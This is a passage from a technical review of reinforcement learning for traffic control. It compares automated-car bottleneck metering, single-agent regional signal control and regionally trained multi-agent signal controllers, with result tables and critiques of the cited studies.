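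Vinitsky and colleagues sent every departing car back to the start of the road during training, so that leaving no longer meant losing future reward. Each training run began with 300 seconds of uncontrolled traffic to fill the road, and after that no car left for good. They decided against continuing to reward cars after they left because cars that left early would collect a lot of reward for events they had hardly influenced, which would make the training signal very noisy. They turned the rerouting off in the tests, in case the cars had learned to exploit it.

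Yan, König and Burgard (2024) point out in *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving* that the trick fixes the number of automated cars, so traffic can't rise and fall during training as it does on a road. Another drawback is that cars could learn to predict when the others will reappear.

The exit problem also arises outside traffic. Cohen and colleagues call the general form posthumous credit assignment, because an agent has to learn the value of events that happen after it has left. The usual solution keeps a placeholder for each departed agent until the whole episode ends. On a road with up to 200 automated cars and constant arrivals, a centralised critic would then need an input slot for every car that might exist, and many of those slots would hold placeholders.

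Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of placeholders on a toy task in which a network had to average up to ten numbers. The more placeholders the input contained, the more examples an ordinary network needed. A network with attention, which can process any number of inputs, learned faster. Their method, MA-POCA, uses this kind of network as the critic. The critic takes input only from the agents still present and estimates the team's future reward, including any earned after an agent leaves. MA-POCA clearly beat the standard methods on tasks in which agents appear and disappear, none of which involved traffic.

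### What the cars achieved

The group trained at 2,400 arrivals an hour, close to the point where the uncontrolled road jams, and then tested at higher rates too. At 3,500 arrivals an hour, the average outflows were as follows, with the spread between runs:

| Penetration rate | Minimal | Minimal + aggregate | Radar + aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,803 ± 83 | 1,813 ± 114 | 1,817 ± 80 |
| 10% | 1,829 ± 46 | 1,863 ± 76 | 1,888 ± 47 |
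| 20% | 1,811 ± 29 | 1,897 ± 46 | 1,980 ± 48 |
| 40% | 1,878 ± 40 | 1,910 ± 46 | 2,034 ± 45 |

Compared with the uncontrolled baseline of 1,550, radar plus aggregate data gave gains of 17% at a 5% penetration rate and 31% at a 40% rate. The paper's headline figures are slightly higher, at 20% and 33%.

When 5% of cars are automated, throughput differs by 14 cars an hour across the three sets of observations, far less than the spread between runs. At 40%, the richest set gives 156 more cars an hour than the poorest. The queue behind each automated car probably explains much of why the gap is larger at 40%. At a penetration rate of p, an average of 1/p − 1 human drivers follow each automated car, which is 19 at 5% and 1.5 at 40%. A car that releases 19 others whenever it moves can't meter traffic finely, even with more information.

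To test whether cars could manage without roadside equipment, the group trained cars on radar alone, at a penetration rate of 10%. Their outflow was about 100 cars an hour lower than with radar plus aggregate data. This loss was roughly 30% of the gain over the uncontrolled road, so the cars achieved roughly 70% of the gain without detectors or radio links.

It isn't clear how these cars judged the state of the bottleneck. They may have inferred it from the speeds of the cars they could see, since a stationary car in the merge suggests a jam. They may instead have found a rule that doesn't depend on the number of cars in the bottleneck, or learned to signal to each other through their speed and spacing. The experiments did not distinguish between these explanations.

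The traffic lights that the group used for comparison run on ALINEA, a long-established ramp-metering method. Every 30 seconds it compares the average number of cars in the bottleneck, n̂, with a target, n*, and adjusts the inflow q it will allow:

new q = old q + K(n* − n̂),

where K sets how strongly it reacts. When the bottleneck is too full, q falls and the red lights last longer. The learned cars matched ALINEA only at a penetration rate of 40% and with radar plus aggregate data. That version saves the cost of the lights but still needs the vehicle count that ALINEA relies on.

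The group also wrote a version of ALINEA for cars, in which each automated car waits at the entrance for the time the formula gives. Despite extensive tuning, it did worse than the learned policies at every penetration rate. Traffic lights can let in two cars at a time, but when an automated car enters, the whole queue behind it enters too.

### What weakened the result

A policy trained at one penetration rate did worse at another, because the right waiting time depends on the length of the queue behind each automated car. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a bottleneck that jams when more than 11 cars enter. When 10% of cars are automated, two automated cars and their queues total 20 cars, so one group has to wait for the other. At 20%, they total 10, and both groups can go at once. A policy trained at 10% and tested at 40% was much too cautious.

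Training on a random penetration rate between 5% and 40% produced a single policy that worked throughout the range. With radar plus aggregate data, it kept throughput at about 1,850 cars an hour at any rate, so it made little use of the extra automated cars. With minimal plus aggregate data, it let through about 100 fewer cars an hour than the policy trained specifically for a 5% rate, but about 250 more than those trained for high rates. The policies trained for high rates therefore cannot have been close to the best possible, which fits the unstable training at 40%.

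Lane changing did more damage. When the group allowed it, outflow fell sharply at low penetration rates, because human drivers moved into whichever lane was flowing to avoid the automated cars that were holding traffic back. At higher rates, the loss was smaller because another automated car soon arrived to replace the one that had gone. The simulator lets cars change lanes instantly, so it may exaggerate the effect. Training with lane changing switched on did not help much. The group suggested painting lines that forbid lane changes near the merge.

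The simulated radar was also unrealistic, since it could detect a car at any distance and through any obstacle. When the group limited its range to 140 or 20 metres, the policies trained on random penetration rates still performed fairly well. However, these cars also had the vehicle count and probably relied on it. The group did not report the same test for cars with radar alone.

### Later work on the same merge

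Yan and colleagues ran a version of that test on the same road layout, training cars that could observe others only within 50 or 100 metres and had no roadside count. This is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), because the critic used information from the whole road while each car acted on its own observations. Their method also avoids the exit problem by treating the entire road as one learner and each car as part of its input, so the reward continues when a car leaves.

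A central controller with a full view of all the cars was also trained for comparison. The table gives the share of arriving cars that got through at 2,500 arrivals an hour, which was 62.3% with no control and 82.4% with ALINEA.

| Penetration rate | Separate cars, 50 m view | Separate cars, 100 m view | Central controller, full view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| 10% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
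| 20% | 69.2% | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| 40% | 71.8% | 81.8% | 81.2% |
| 80% | 71.4% | 84.5% | 83.4% |

At rates of 10% and above, extending the view from 50 to 100 metres raised the share by 7 to 13 percentage points. Extending it from 100 metres to the whole road added at most 2 points, and at the two highest rates the central controller did slightly worse. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the problem. With 16 automated cars near the merge and six possible actions each, there are 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, joint actions, and distant cars add input but little useful information.

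In heavier traffic of 3,000 arrivals an hour, ALINEA, which controls a conventional traffic light, let 68.7% of vehicles through on this road, and none of the learned controllers did better. Automated cars that each made their own decisions came close, at 67.6% with a penetration rate of 40%.

Yan and colleagues also examined overly cautious automated cars on a motorway with a slip road. When these cars merged only into large gaps, they queued at the end of the slip road and blocked everyone behind them. With 80% of cars automated, only about 30% of the slip-road traffic got through. With the trained policy, the automated cars already on the motorway made room, and the share roughly tripled, though the cars that gave way had slightly longer trips.

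In *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2025), a roadside unit sends cars data about the whole merging zone, and each car chooses when to change lanes and what gap to keep. This improved merging success, traffic flow and safety in simulation.

Another approach replaces most of the learning with planning. *Rollout* means simulating each possible action a few steps ahead, using a simple rule for all later choices, and picking the action with the best simulated result. *A Multi-Agent Rollout Approach for Highway Bottleneck Decongenston in Mixed Autonomy* (2024) uses rollout to decide when automated cars at a bottleneck should speed up or slow down to regulate the speed of human drivers.

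*Optimizing Highway Traffic Flow in Mixed Autonomy* (Liu, Xie and Xiong, 2025) develops a method for automated cars to merge on a stretch of the Hujin Expressway in Shanghai that narrows from three lanes to two. Each automated car plans its speeds for the next seven seconds, taking the others' latest plans into account. The cars plan in turn, starting with the one whose plan would help most, and repeat the round until the result stops improving.

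Planning in order greatly reduces computation. With three possible speeds, seven steps and eight cars, a central planner would have to compare 3⁵⁶ joint plans, about 5 × 10²⁶. Eight cars planning in turn compare 8 × 3⁷, or 17,496, plans in each round. The method also shortens the seven-second horizon when the later steps would change little.

When 15% of cars were automated, the average travel time fell from 191.5 seconds to 158.4 (17%). A central planner cut it by 13%, and two learned methods with centralised training, MAPPO and HAPPO, cut it by 11% and 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the changing number of cars, which learned methods of this type handle badly. The central planner was best when fewer than 8% of cars were automated, but above 10% its solver often settled on poor plans.

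The computation in this system is spread across the cars, but each car needs the current plans of the others, and the simulation assumes that those plans arrive without delay. Vinitsky's radar-only cars avoided that dependence, with some loss of outflow.

The results differ on the share of automated cars at which the benefit stops growing. Liu and colleagues saw it level off at about 15%, while the outflow on the simulated Bay Bridge was still rising at 40%. Wang, He and Li offer a theoretical reason to expect the benefit to rise unevenly. In their model of a weaving section, through traffic either stays in the lane where others join and leave or moves over to avoid it. Human drivers choose whichever is quicker for them, and a central operator moves some automated cars over to reduce total delay. If an automated car moves over, a human driver who would have done so may now stay, and total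 delay is unchanged. Total delay falls only when the share of automated cars passes certain thresholds, so a trial that adds a few cars between two thresholds could find no benefit.

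## One agent setting every signal in a region

A group at Shenzhen Technology University argues that a single agent should set every signal in a region. Their reason is that traffic signals stay in place and a control centre can collect data on all of them, whereas automated cars come and go and each carries its own computer. Li, Niu and colleagues (2025) made the case in March. Li, Zeng and Yu (2025) developed the design in November in *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, and a third paper tested it under changing demand.

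The group says that drones and warehouse vehicles have to act on their own, but that one centre already controls traffic signals and can monitor every road. Splitting the signals among agents gives each agent a partial view, which the designers then have to compensate for by having the agents exchange messages. It also brings back non-stationarity. The group calls multi-agent control a "second-best solution", and the November paper describes the single-agent approach as "imperative".

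If a control centre already receives data from every signal, limiting each signal to its own detectors discards some of that data. But designers also split signals among agents to keep the learning problem small, and having a control centre doesn't make that problem smaller. The centre could also run 25 separate policies, each with all the data.

### Queues and signal settings in one matrix

The agent in the November design reads one number for each road and one for each signal. The number for a road is its queue length, the count of cars stopped at a red light in the straight-ahead lanes at the downstream end. This is hard to measure with induction loops in the road, so Li and colleagues propose estimating it from probe vehicles (ride-hailing cars and cars whose drivers use navigation apps), which they say make up 10% to 30% of traffic. A longer queue makes more of the next platoon stop,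 so the probe vehicles' travel times indicate its length.

The simulations skip this step and count queues from every car, in both training and testing. Li and colleagues expect the difference to be minimal, but it may not be when there are few probe vehicles. If 10% of cars report their travel times, a platoon of 20 cars has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of including no probe vehicle. If 30% report them, the chance is below 0.1%.

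For M signals, the agent's input is an M-by-M matrix. The diagonal holds the signals' settings. The entry in row i and column j holds the queue on the road from signal i to signal j, or zero if there is no such road. A three-by-three grid gives 81 entries, of which 9 are settings, 24 are queues and 48 are always zero. The March version used a plain list of the same quantities. Li and colleagues adopted the matrix so that the input would include the road map, although an empty road and a missing road both appear as zero. Queue values are capped at 50, about the number of cars that can go straight through in one cycle, so the agent cannot tell a queue of 50 from a queue of 100.

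### One signal at a time

Every signal runs a 100-second cycle. The agent controls only the split, which is the number of seconds per cycle given to north-south traffic. The split starts at 50 seconds and can range from 30 to 70. If the eastbound road from signal A to signal B is filling up, the agent can raise the split at A, which shortens the east-west green that feeds the road, or lower the split at B, which lengthens the green that empties it.

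The agent cannot change the offset, the lag between the start of one signal's cycle and the start of the next signal's. Offsets produce green waves, in which a platoon of vehicles reaches each light as it turns green. Green waves are one of the main reasons for coordinating neighbouring signals, so this central controller is missing an important means of coordination.

At each decision, a signal's split could go down one step, stay the same or go up one step. With M signals, there are 3^M joint actions, which is 19,683 for nine signals and about 847 billion for the 25 in the test region. Li and colleagues instead have the agent choose one signal and one of the three changes, which leaves 3M actions, or 27 for nine signals and 75 for 25.

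The changes accumulate, so the agent can still reach any combination of splits, but slowly. In the March paper it decides every 25 seconds and moves one split by 3 seconds. Changing each of 25 signals once takes more than ten minutes, and changing each of 100 would take about 42. If a morning peak required all 25 splits to move by 12 seconds, the agent would need 100 decisions, again about 42 minutes. Local controllers that each moved one step per cycle would finish in under seven minutes. Li and colleagues chose the short interval because of this delay.

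The general result that a central controller can do at least as well as any set of local ones doesn't apply here, because it assumes a free choice of joint action and this agent can change only one signal per decision. The restriction probably makes learning easier, since the agent can link what happens next to a single change.

The November settings are slower still, with 2-second steps and 144 decisions in four hours, or one every 100 seconds. If those decisions are shared equally among 25 signals, each signal gets fewer than six changes per run.

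### The reward and the learning algorithm

The agent receives no penalty for a road with a queue of 10 or fewer cars. For 11 to 24 cars the penalty equals the queue length, and from 25 upwards it is ten times the queue length, so it jumps from 24 to 250 when one more car joins a queue of 24. The reward is the sum of these penalties over all roads. The Mainz speed controller updated each value using only its own stretch of road, but this agent learns from the effect of each change on the whole region.

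A second version of the reward also penalises travel time. The November formula adds the travel time of all vehicles in the region to the penalty once for each congested road and ten times for each heavily congested road. It therefore does not penalise travel time when all queues are short.

The group trained the agent with DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm known for learning to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. It first learns a model of the environment, called a world model, and then practises inside it:

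1. An encoder compresses the current input into a short code.
2. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, predicts the next code from the memory and the latest action.
3. From the memory and the code, the model predicts the reward and reconstructs the input, which forces the code to keep the useful information.
4. An actor and a critic train on sequences that the model generates, with no need to run the traffic simulator.

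This saves simulation time. The main setting is the training ratio, the number of stored steps the program replays for each new step in the simulator. Training finished within 48 hours on one workstation at ratios of 64, 128 and 256. Higher ratios generally led to faster learning in the regional papers, but Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control*, found no evidence of this on a single corridor. Their agent also chose a change for every signal at once, and they did not compare it with the one-signal version on the same roads.

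### Results against signals that never change

The March test region has 25 intersections and 80 one-way roads. Each run covered four hours of traffic after a half-hour warm-up, in a simplified mode of the simulator SUMO that runs about 100 times faster than the detailed one. The only baseline was signals with fixed splits.

With those fixed signals, queues repeatedly exceeded 50 cars. Under the agent, no queue exceeded 40 and few exceeded 30. When the reward included travel time, the average trip took 63% as long as with fixed signals. The November paper gives a different step size, decision interval and travel-time formula but reports the same queue results and the same 63%, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment.

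A plan with equal splits is easy to beat when traffic is uneven. In a scenario from the November paper, the main flow runs from west to east. An engineer could set a fixed split of 30 without any reinforcement learning, which would give that flow 70 seconds of each cycle instead of 50.

Li, Niu and Yu (2025), in *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations*, trained an agent on fixed demand and then tested it with demand varied by 10%, 20% and 30%, with five runs at each level. Traffic between each origin and destination rose or fell at random, with about equal probability, so the test mostly redistributed traffic and added little to the region's total load.

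According to the abstract, the agent has "robust anti-fluctuation capability", but the results are less favourable. Queues of 20 to 40 cars became more common at 10%, and queues of 25 or more became steadily more common at 20% and 30%. According to the results section, the model "faces challenges" in keeping traffic stable. The plan is to vary demand during training, which is sensible because a world model trained on only one demand pattern provides no practice with others.

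None of the three papers compares its agent with a multi-agent method, or even with a simple local rule that responds to queues. The corridor paper lists a comparison with multi-agent methods as future work. The results show that one agent can learn to run 25 signals better than a fixed plan does, but they are no evidence that it does better than 25 agents would, which is the claim the group's argument depends on. The group has also not yet tested its claim that single-agent learning now scales, since it leaves networks of hundreds of intersections to later work.

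### Other ways to choose a joint action

Li and colleagues present a choice between giving the agent 3^M actions and letting it make only one change at a time. Other designs can change every signal at once with only 3M outputs.

| How the controller chooses | Outputs for 9 signals | Outputs for 25 signals | Signals that can change per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output for each joint action | 19,683 | 847 billion | All |
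| One signal and one change | 27 | 75 | One |
| Three outputs per signal, chosen independently | 27 | 75 | All |
| Three outputs per signal, chosen in sequence | 27 | 75 | All |

**Independent outputs.** The simplest of these designs is a factorised policy, π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s), in which one network reads the whole state and gives separate action probabilities for each signal. When the controller reads the full state, at least one optimal policy picks a single joint action in each state, and separate outputs can represent that policy. At the two-car merge, for example, one output can send car 1 while the other holds car 2. The design is weaker during learning, while the choices are still random, because the controller cannot make one signal's choice depend on another's.

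Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*. It chooses the agents' actions one at a time, basing each choice on the actions already chosen. The method relies on a theorem about the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. The advantage of a joint action equals the sum of the individual agents' advantages, provided that each is measured given the actions of the earlier agents.

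In the merge game, for example, the average reward is 1.25 if each car goes half the time. Once car 1 has chosen to go, the average rises to 1.5, so its advantage is 0.25. If car 2 then waits, the reward is 2, so its advantage is 0.5. The two advantages add up to 0.75, the gain from 1.25 to 2. The agents can therefore choose in turn, and if each picks an action with a positive advantage, the team is certain to beat its average. For 25 signals, that means comparing 75 options instead of 847 billion.

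This guarantees an improvement but not the best joint action. The order can also matter because early choices constrain later ones, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, and a street grid has no natural first signal.

**Attention across outputs.** *SAINT* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing the signals' actions in order by using attention, which updates the network's representation of each signal using those of the others. The network then outputs all the signals' probabilities at once. Each signal's action is still drawn independently given the traffic state, although the paper presents the method as a way to capture dependencies between actions. In principle, SAINT can represent the same joint policies as plain independent outputs, so its advantage has to come from better learning.

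The advantage is modest in traffic. On a simulated network of four irregular intersections with 375 joint actions, the average penalty was 12,835 for the best version of SAINT, 13,996 for outputs in sequence, 14,201 for independent outputs and 14,443 for one output per joint action. The worst of the twelve SAINT versions scored 13,745. Standard deviations ranged from about 500 to 1,200, so some of these gaps are uncertain. Independent outputs and one output per joint action differed by less than 2%, which suggests that 375 joint actions were still few enough to handle directly. SAINT took 18 minutes to reach the final score that independent outputs reached in 66.

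Some tasks also need a view of the whole network because their constraints apply to all the roads together. The controller in *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* uses one transformer that observes every road, and a safety guard replaces any set of lane reversals that would break the network's connectivity. An agent with data from only its own road could not check connectivity.

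### One controller against many

Two of these studies come closer to making the comparison missing from the Shenzhen papers. Landers and colleagues also trained MAPPO, a method of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). On the four-intersection road network, MAPPO did no better than a neural network that had the full view and chose each signal's action independently, and its training was less stable.

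Su, Sun and Deng (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decision Transformer for Multi-Agent Traffic Coordination*, tested larger networks, including 16 intersections in Atlanta and 15 in Boston. Their controller, MADT, learns from recorded traffic. It predicts which actions go with a given total reward, and at run time the operator asks for a high total. It combines data from neighbouring intersections and sets all the signals at once, every five seconds. These are the average travel times on a simulated four-by-four grid:

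| Method | Information used when running | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | None | 523 |
| MaxPressure, a rule that serves the movement with the largest excess of upstream over downstream queue | Queues around the intersection | 445 |
| MAPPO | Each signal's observations | 419 |
| Decision Transformer, separate for each signal | Each signal's observations | 415 |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | All signals, in sequence | 409 |
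| CoLight | Neighbouring signals | 402 |
| MADT | All signals, in parallel | 378 |

Every other method beat fixed timing by at least 14%, so that comparison is weak evidence on whether one agent is better than many. The central controller that chose in sequence was no better than CoLight, whose signals share data with their neighbours. MADT was clearly the best, but it learned from 1,000 simulated hours of traffic, while the MAPPO and CoLight agents learned from 200. MADT's travel times rose by about 3% when messages passed only between neighbours, and by 8% to 10% with local data alone. MADT also learned to offset neighbouring greens by 8 to 12 seconds over 400 metres. The Shenzhen agent cannot learn this kind of coordination because its offsets are fixed.

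How much a central controller can gain depends on how closely the agents' choices are linked. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measured this for maintenance planning, using systems of four components, small enough to compute a near-optimal central plan. When all four components had to work, separate agents did 0.3% worse than that plan on average. When only one had to work, they did 10.3% worse on average, or 6.3% worse with the best method, because the agents had to settle which of them would act. Signals A and B are in a similar position when either could relieve the full road between them, and separate agents might both act and overcorrect.

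### Delay, data and the single server

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes the standard case against central control. It argues that collecting every measurement in one place causes delay and failures, that a central agent loses the layout of the network, and that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of intersections. The output designs above deal with the growth in joint actions, and representing the roads as a matrix or graph largely preserves the layout.

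Delay matters less when controlling signals than when controlling cars. An agent that decides every 25 seconds can tolerate a second or two of lag, and the March design needs only 105 numbers per decision. Its sensors are probably slower than its network links, because a probe vehicle's travel time is known only after the vehicle has left the road, often after waiting at a red light. Computation is also fast at this scale. MADT took 13 milliseconds to set 16 signals and 27 milliseconds to set 36.

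Larger networks are harder to control with one agent. Su and colleagues expect computing time to grow with the square of the number of signals, so 1,000 signals would take about 21 seconds, four times the interval between decisions, unless each signal attended only to those nearby. *HALO* (2025) rules out full attention across thousands of intersections because it takes too much computation. It groups them into subregions, with a central policy that sends the same guidance to all of them. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026) calls observing the whole network "optimal but unscalable" and gives each signal its neighbours' data instead. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025), which concerns training region by region, treats multi-agent methods as essential because intersections affect each other,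 but that is an equally good reason to use one controller.

Dependence on one server remains a drawback, and a later section covers the evidence on failures. The Shenzhen design should limit the disruption because the agent only adjusts splits, so each signal can keep running its last plan if commands stop arriving. However, that plan may have been set for the morning peak, and the signals would still be running it in the evening, when the main flow is in the opposite direction.

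## The same signals trained together, by region and separately

The Shenzhen group never compared its single agent with a team of agents on the same roads. Other researchers have compared several arrangements on one network. The most detailed comparison covers a compromise in which signals learn together within a region but separately from the rest of the city.

Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos (2025), in *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 21 signals on a five-by-five grid with no lights at its four corners. They compared two versions of their design, SEMI-CTDE, with separately trained signals and with a conventional controller that uses no learning. They did not test a single controller for all 21 signals, an approach they consider unworkable for a whole city.

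### Cutting a network into regions

Researchers originally grouped signals into regions to limit the number of joint actions a central agent chooses from. Four signals with eight options each have 4,096 joint actions, while 21 such signals have about 9 billion billion.

*Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) describes two early designs. In 2016, Chu, Qu and Wang divided a network into regions and trained one central agent for each. A later system, CODER, added a global agent that combined the regional agents' value estimates to coordinate the whole network. According to the 2020 paper, CODER needs nearly as much communication as full central control, and an attack on the global agent would disable the system. Without a global agent, the regions have no way to cooperate. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this an open problem and add a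 way for regional agents to exchange traffic data.

Rezaali and colleagues use regions differently. A region determines which signals learn together, and each signal still chooses its own action. To draw the regions, they run a warm-up simulation, record the average queues, and give each road from intersection u to intersection v a strength:

μ(u, v) = min(σ(u), σ(v)) × p(u, v).

Here σ is the average congestion feeding into an intersection, and p(u, v) is u's share of the congestion at all the intersections that feed v. Suppose σ is 6 at u and 4 at v, and u accounts for half of the congestion upstream of v. The strength is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. A road therefore has a high strength only if both ends are busy and much of the congestion upstream of v is at u.

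The method discards every road whose strength is below a threshold α, and each group of intersections that is still connected becomes a region. Two signals may therefore share a region only because each is linked to a third. The regions then stay fixed, so if traffic runs in different directions in the morning and evening peaks, regions drawn from one peak may suit the other badly. Rezaali and colleagues cite another method that redraws its regions from live traffic densities.

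### One network for each region

All the signals in a region use the same neural network, trained by double deep Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state by the highest of several noisy estimates, so its values are too high. Double deep Q-learning picks the next action with the current network but takes that action's value from an older copy of the network.

Each signal chooses one of four movements (north-south or east-west, straight ahead or turning left) and a green of 5 or 15 seconds. A T-junction lacks some movements, so a fixed rule removes the impossible options before the signal picks the remaining option with the highest value. Because greens differ in length, signals decide at different moments. Each signal stores its observations, action and reward in a memory shared across the region, and the network trains on samples from that memory.

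The reward mixes a local part and a regional part:

r = β × r_local + (1 − β) × r_regional.

The local part is the negative of the average queue at the signal's own intersection. The two versions of the design differ in the regional part and in the corresponding data each signal receives.

**OneHop** uses only the adjacent signals in the same region. A signal receives each neighbour's queues, current phase and time until its next decision. The regional reward is minus the sum of the neighbours' average queues, and β is 0.7. If a signal has an average queue of 4 cars and its two neighbours have 6 and 3, the reward is 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−9) = −5.5. A neighbour across a regional boundary counts as zero.

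**RegionWide** gives each signal a summary of the entire region, made up of the average queues, the share of signals in each phase, the share of approaches with more than 15 stationary cars, and an estimate of traffic crossing the region's boundary. The regional reward penalises queues, overfull approaches and signals in yellow, and adds a bonus for the boundary flow, with β set to 0.5. As written, the bonus counts any rise in the number of cars on boundary roads, so a growing queue there would also increase the bonus.

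### Results for each traffic pattern

All the learned controllers trained on steady traffic of 2.2 cars a second, in 225 runs of five simulated hours each. The tests used traffic that rose to a peak and fell again, averaging between 0.6 and 1.1 cars a second. Patterns whose names begin with G follow a symmetrical bell curve, and those beginning with W follow a Weibull curve, which can be lopsided. The conventional controller was actuated control, which extends a green light while detectors keep registering cars. The table gives the average number of seconds each car spent standing still, over ten test runs.

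| Pattern | Actuated | Separate networks | Regional network, local data only | OneHop | RegionWide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 (light) | 34.3 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 28.3 | 38.4 |
| W2 (light) | 39.0 | 37.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 40.4 |
| G1 (light) | 50.1 | 45.2 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 47.4 |
| G2 (heavy) | 74.8 | 67.9 | 72.3 | 67.7 | 65.9 |
| W3 (heavy) | 76.1 | 66.9 | 72.9 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| W4 (heaviest) | 91.3 | 400.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 76.0 |

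In light traffic, OneHop cut waiting by 16% to 21% compared with separate networks. In heavy traffic, RegionWide was best. Its lead over separate networks was only 2% to 3% in G2 and W3, but in W4 the separately trained signals failed to control the congestion. Their average wait varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 214 seconds.

In Rezaali and colleagues' figures, actuated control beat separate networks and RegionWide in W1, RegionWide in W2, and every learned controller except RegionWide in W4. This contradicts their statement that every learned controller consistently beat actuated control. Neither version of SEMI-CTDE was best throughout, so an operator would have to know the traffic demand before choosing one.

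The ranking also changed within a single run. In G2, RegionWide had the shortest waits around the peak, while OneHop and actuated control did better before and after it. Separate networks and the regional network with local data could not clear the queues left from the peak. A controller that switched between RegionWide and OneHop as traffic built up might beat both, but the study did not test one.

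### Which part of the design helps

The fourth column of the table shows results for the shared network without the regional data and reward, so the effect of sharing can be seen separately. Sharing a network alone reduced waiting by 4% to 9% in light traffic. It increased waiting by 6% in G2 and 9% in W3, although it prevented the collapse in W4. Rezaali and colleagues suggest that a shared network learns faster from pooled experience, while separate networks have more combined capacity for heavy traffic.

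Adding the neighbours' data and queues, as OneHop does, cut waiting by about another 12% in light traffic. Adding region-wide data instead made results 10% to 19% worse in light traffic and 9% to 19% better in heavy traffic than the shared network with local data only. The paper's explanation is that a light queue affects only the next signal or two, so a regional average hides the local conditions that matter. The average becomes informative when queues spill back across several junctions.

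The experiment does not test regional rewards with local observations, the case that matters most for the cost of running such a system. OneHop and RegionWide change both what a signal observes and what it is rewarded for, so their results do not show which change produced the gain. The reward is used only in training, while the observations need working communication links on the street. If most of the gain came from the reward, signals could keep it while running on their own detectors.

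The study also does not test whether the regions matter, because it has no version with one network for all 21 signals and none with randomly drawn regions. The gains could therefore come from sharing data with neighbours, with the particular boundaries adding little.

### Is the execution decentralised?

Rezaali and colleagues describe execution as fully decentralised, because each signal acts for itself and regions exchange nothing while running. Only the version with local data is decentralised in the strict sense, though. Under RegionWide, each decision uses queues and phases from every signal in the region, and under OneHop it uses data from up to four neighbours.

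In the paper, each signal also queries a regional network, which suggests a server for each region. Every signal could easily store its own copy instead, because the network has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, or roughly 200,000 weights, which take up less than a megabyte. The signals would still need the links that carry their neighbours' data.

"Centralised" is just as imprecise when it describes training. Wang and colleagues' review of signal control separates two purposes of centralised training, sharing one policy among agents and supervising agents with global information. The regional network with local data only shares a policy. OneHop and RegionWide also use some global information for supervision, through the reward. None of the three versions has a centralised critic.

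Researchers also disagree about how to label other regional systems. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using Constrained Network Partition and Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its system, RegionLight, as centralised learning with decentralised execution because its regional agents share network weights and experience. Rezaali and colleagues list it under decentralised training and execution, reasoning that each region learns independently.

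### A central controller on the same grid

An older study, *DRLE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), did include one controller for the whole network. A server at a mobile phone mast collected data from connected vehicles and controlled 25 signals. Every second, each signal could switch or stay as it was.

A single agent using deep Q-learning had 2²⁵ joint actions to choose from, about 34 million. In the multi-agent version, each signal had two actions, and all 25 signals shared one network. The table gives average speeds and the average number of vehicles stopped across the grid at any moment.

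| Controller | Stopped vehicles | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 95.0 | 13.4 |
| Actuated | 13.1 | 18.3 |
| One agent, deep Q-learning | 2.1 | 16.7 |
| 25 agents, deep Q-learning | 2.2 | 18.1 |
| One agent, PPO (an actor-critic method) | 9.8 | 15.1 |
| 25 agents, PPO | 1.7 | 18.2 |

With deep Q-learning, the single-agent and multi-agent versions performed about equally, but the multi-agent version trained in a quarter of the time. With PPO, the single agent did much worse.

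The drop to a quarter of the training time comes from splitting up the actions, so it is little evidence on whether information should be central. In the paper's formulas, each signal's value Q_c(s, a_c) depends on the state s of the whole area, and the server makes the decisions. The design is much the same as a central controller with two outputs per signal, 50 in all, which the previous section described as a standard way to avoid listing joint actions. "Decentralized" in the system's full name refers to the choice of actions, and Zhou and colleagues say that training is centralised.

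They also offer a proof that the split loses nothing. It writes the value of a joint action as a sum with one term per signal:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Qₙ(s, aₙ).

This assumes that a signal's future reward does not depend on what the other signals do now, which is false when one signal's green fills the next signal's road. The two-car merge game is a simple counterexample. If its rewards were a sum of one term per car, the rewards for "both go" and "both wait" would have the same total as the rewards for the two mixed outcomes. The first total is 1 + 0 = 1, and the second is 2 + 2 = 4.

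The experiments were a weak test of this assumption. Cars only drove straight ahead, and with the good controllers about two of the roughly 230 cars on the grid were stationary at any moment. Signals that rarely have queues have little to coordinate, so one would expect central and separate decisions to perform about equally well.

### Joint training for signals that act alone

Zhang, Yang and Zha (2019), in *Integrating independent and centralized multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signal network optimization*, compared ways to train signals that each act on local data. Their method, QCOMBO, trains two kinds of value estimate. Each signal has a local estimate Qⁿ(oⁿ, aⁿ), trained on its own reward, which it uses to choose actions. A global estimate Q(s, a) learns from a reward for the whole network, and a third training term penalises disagreement between the two:

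½ (Q(s, a) − Σ kⁿ Qⁿ(oⁿ, aⁿ))²,

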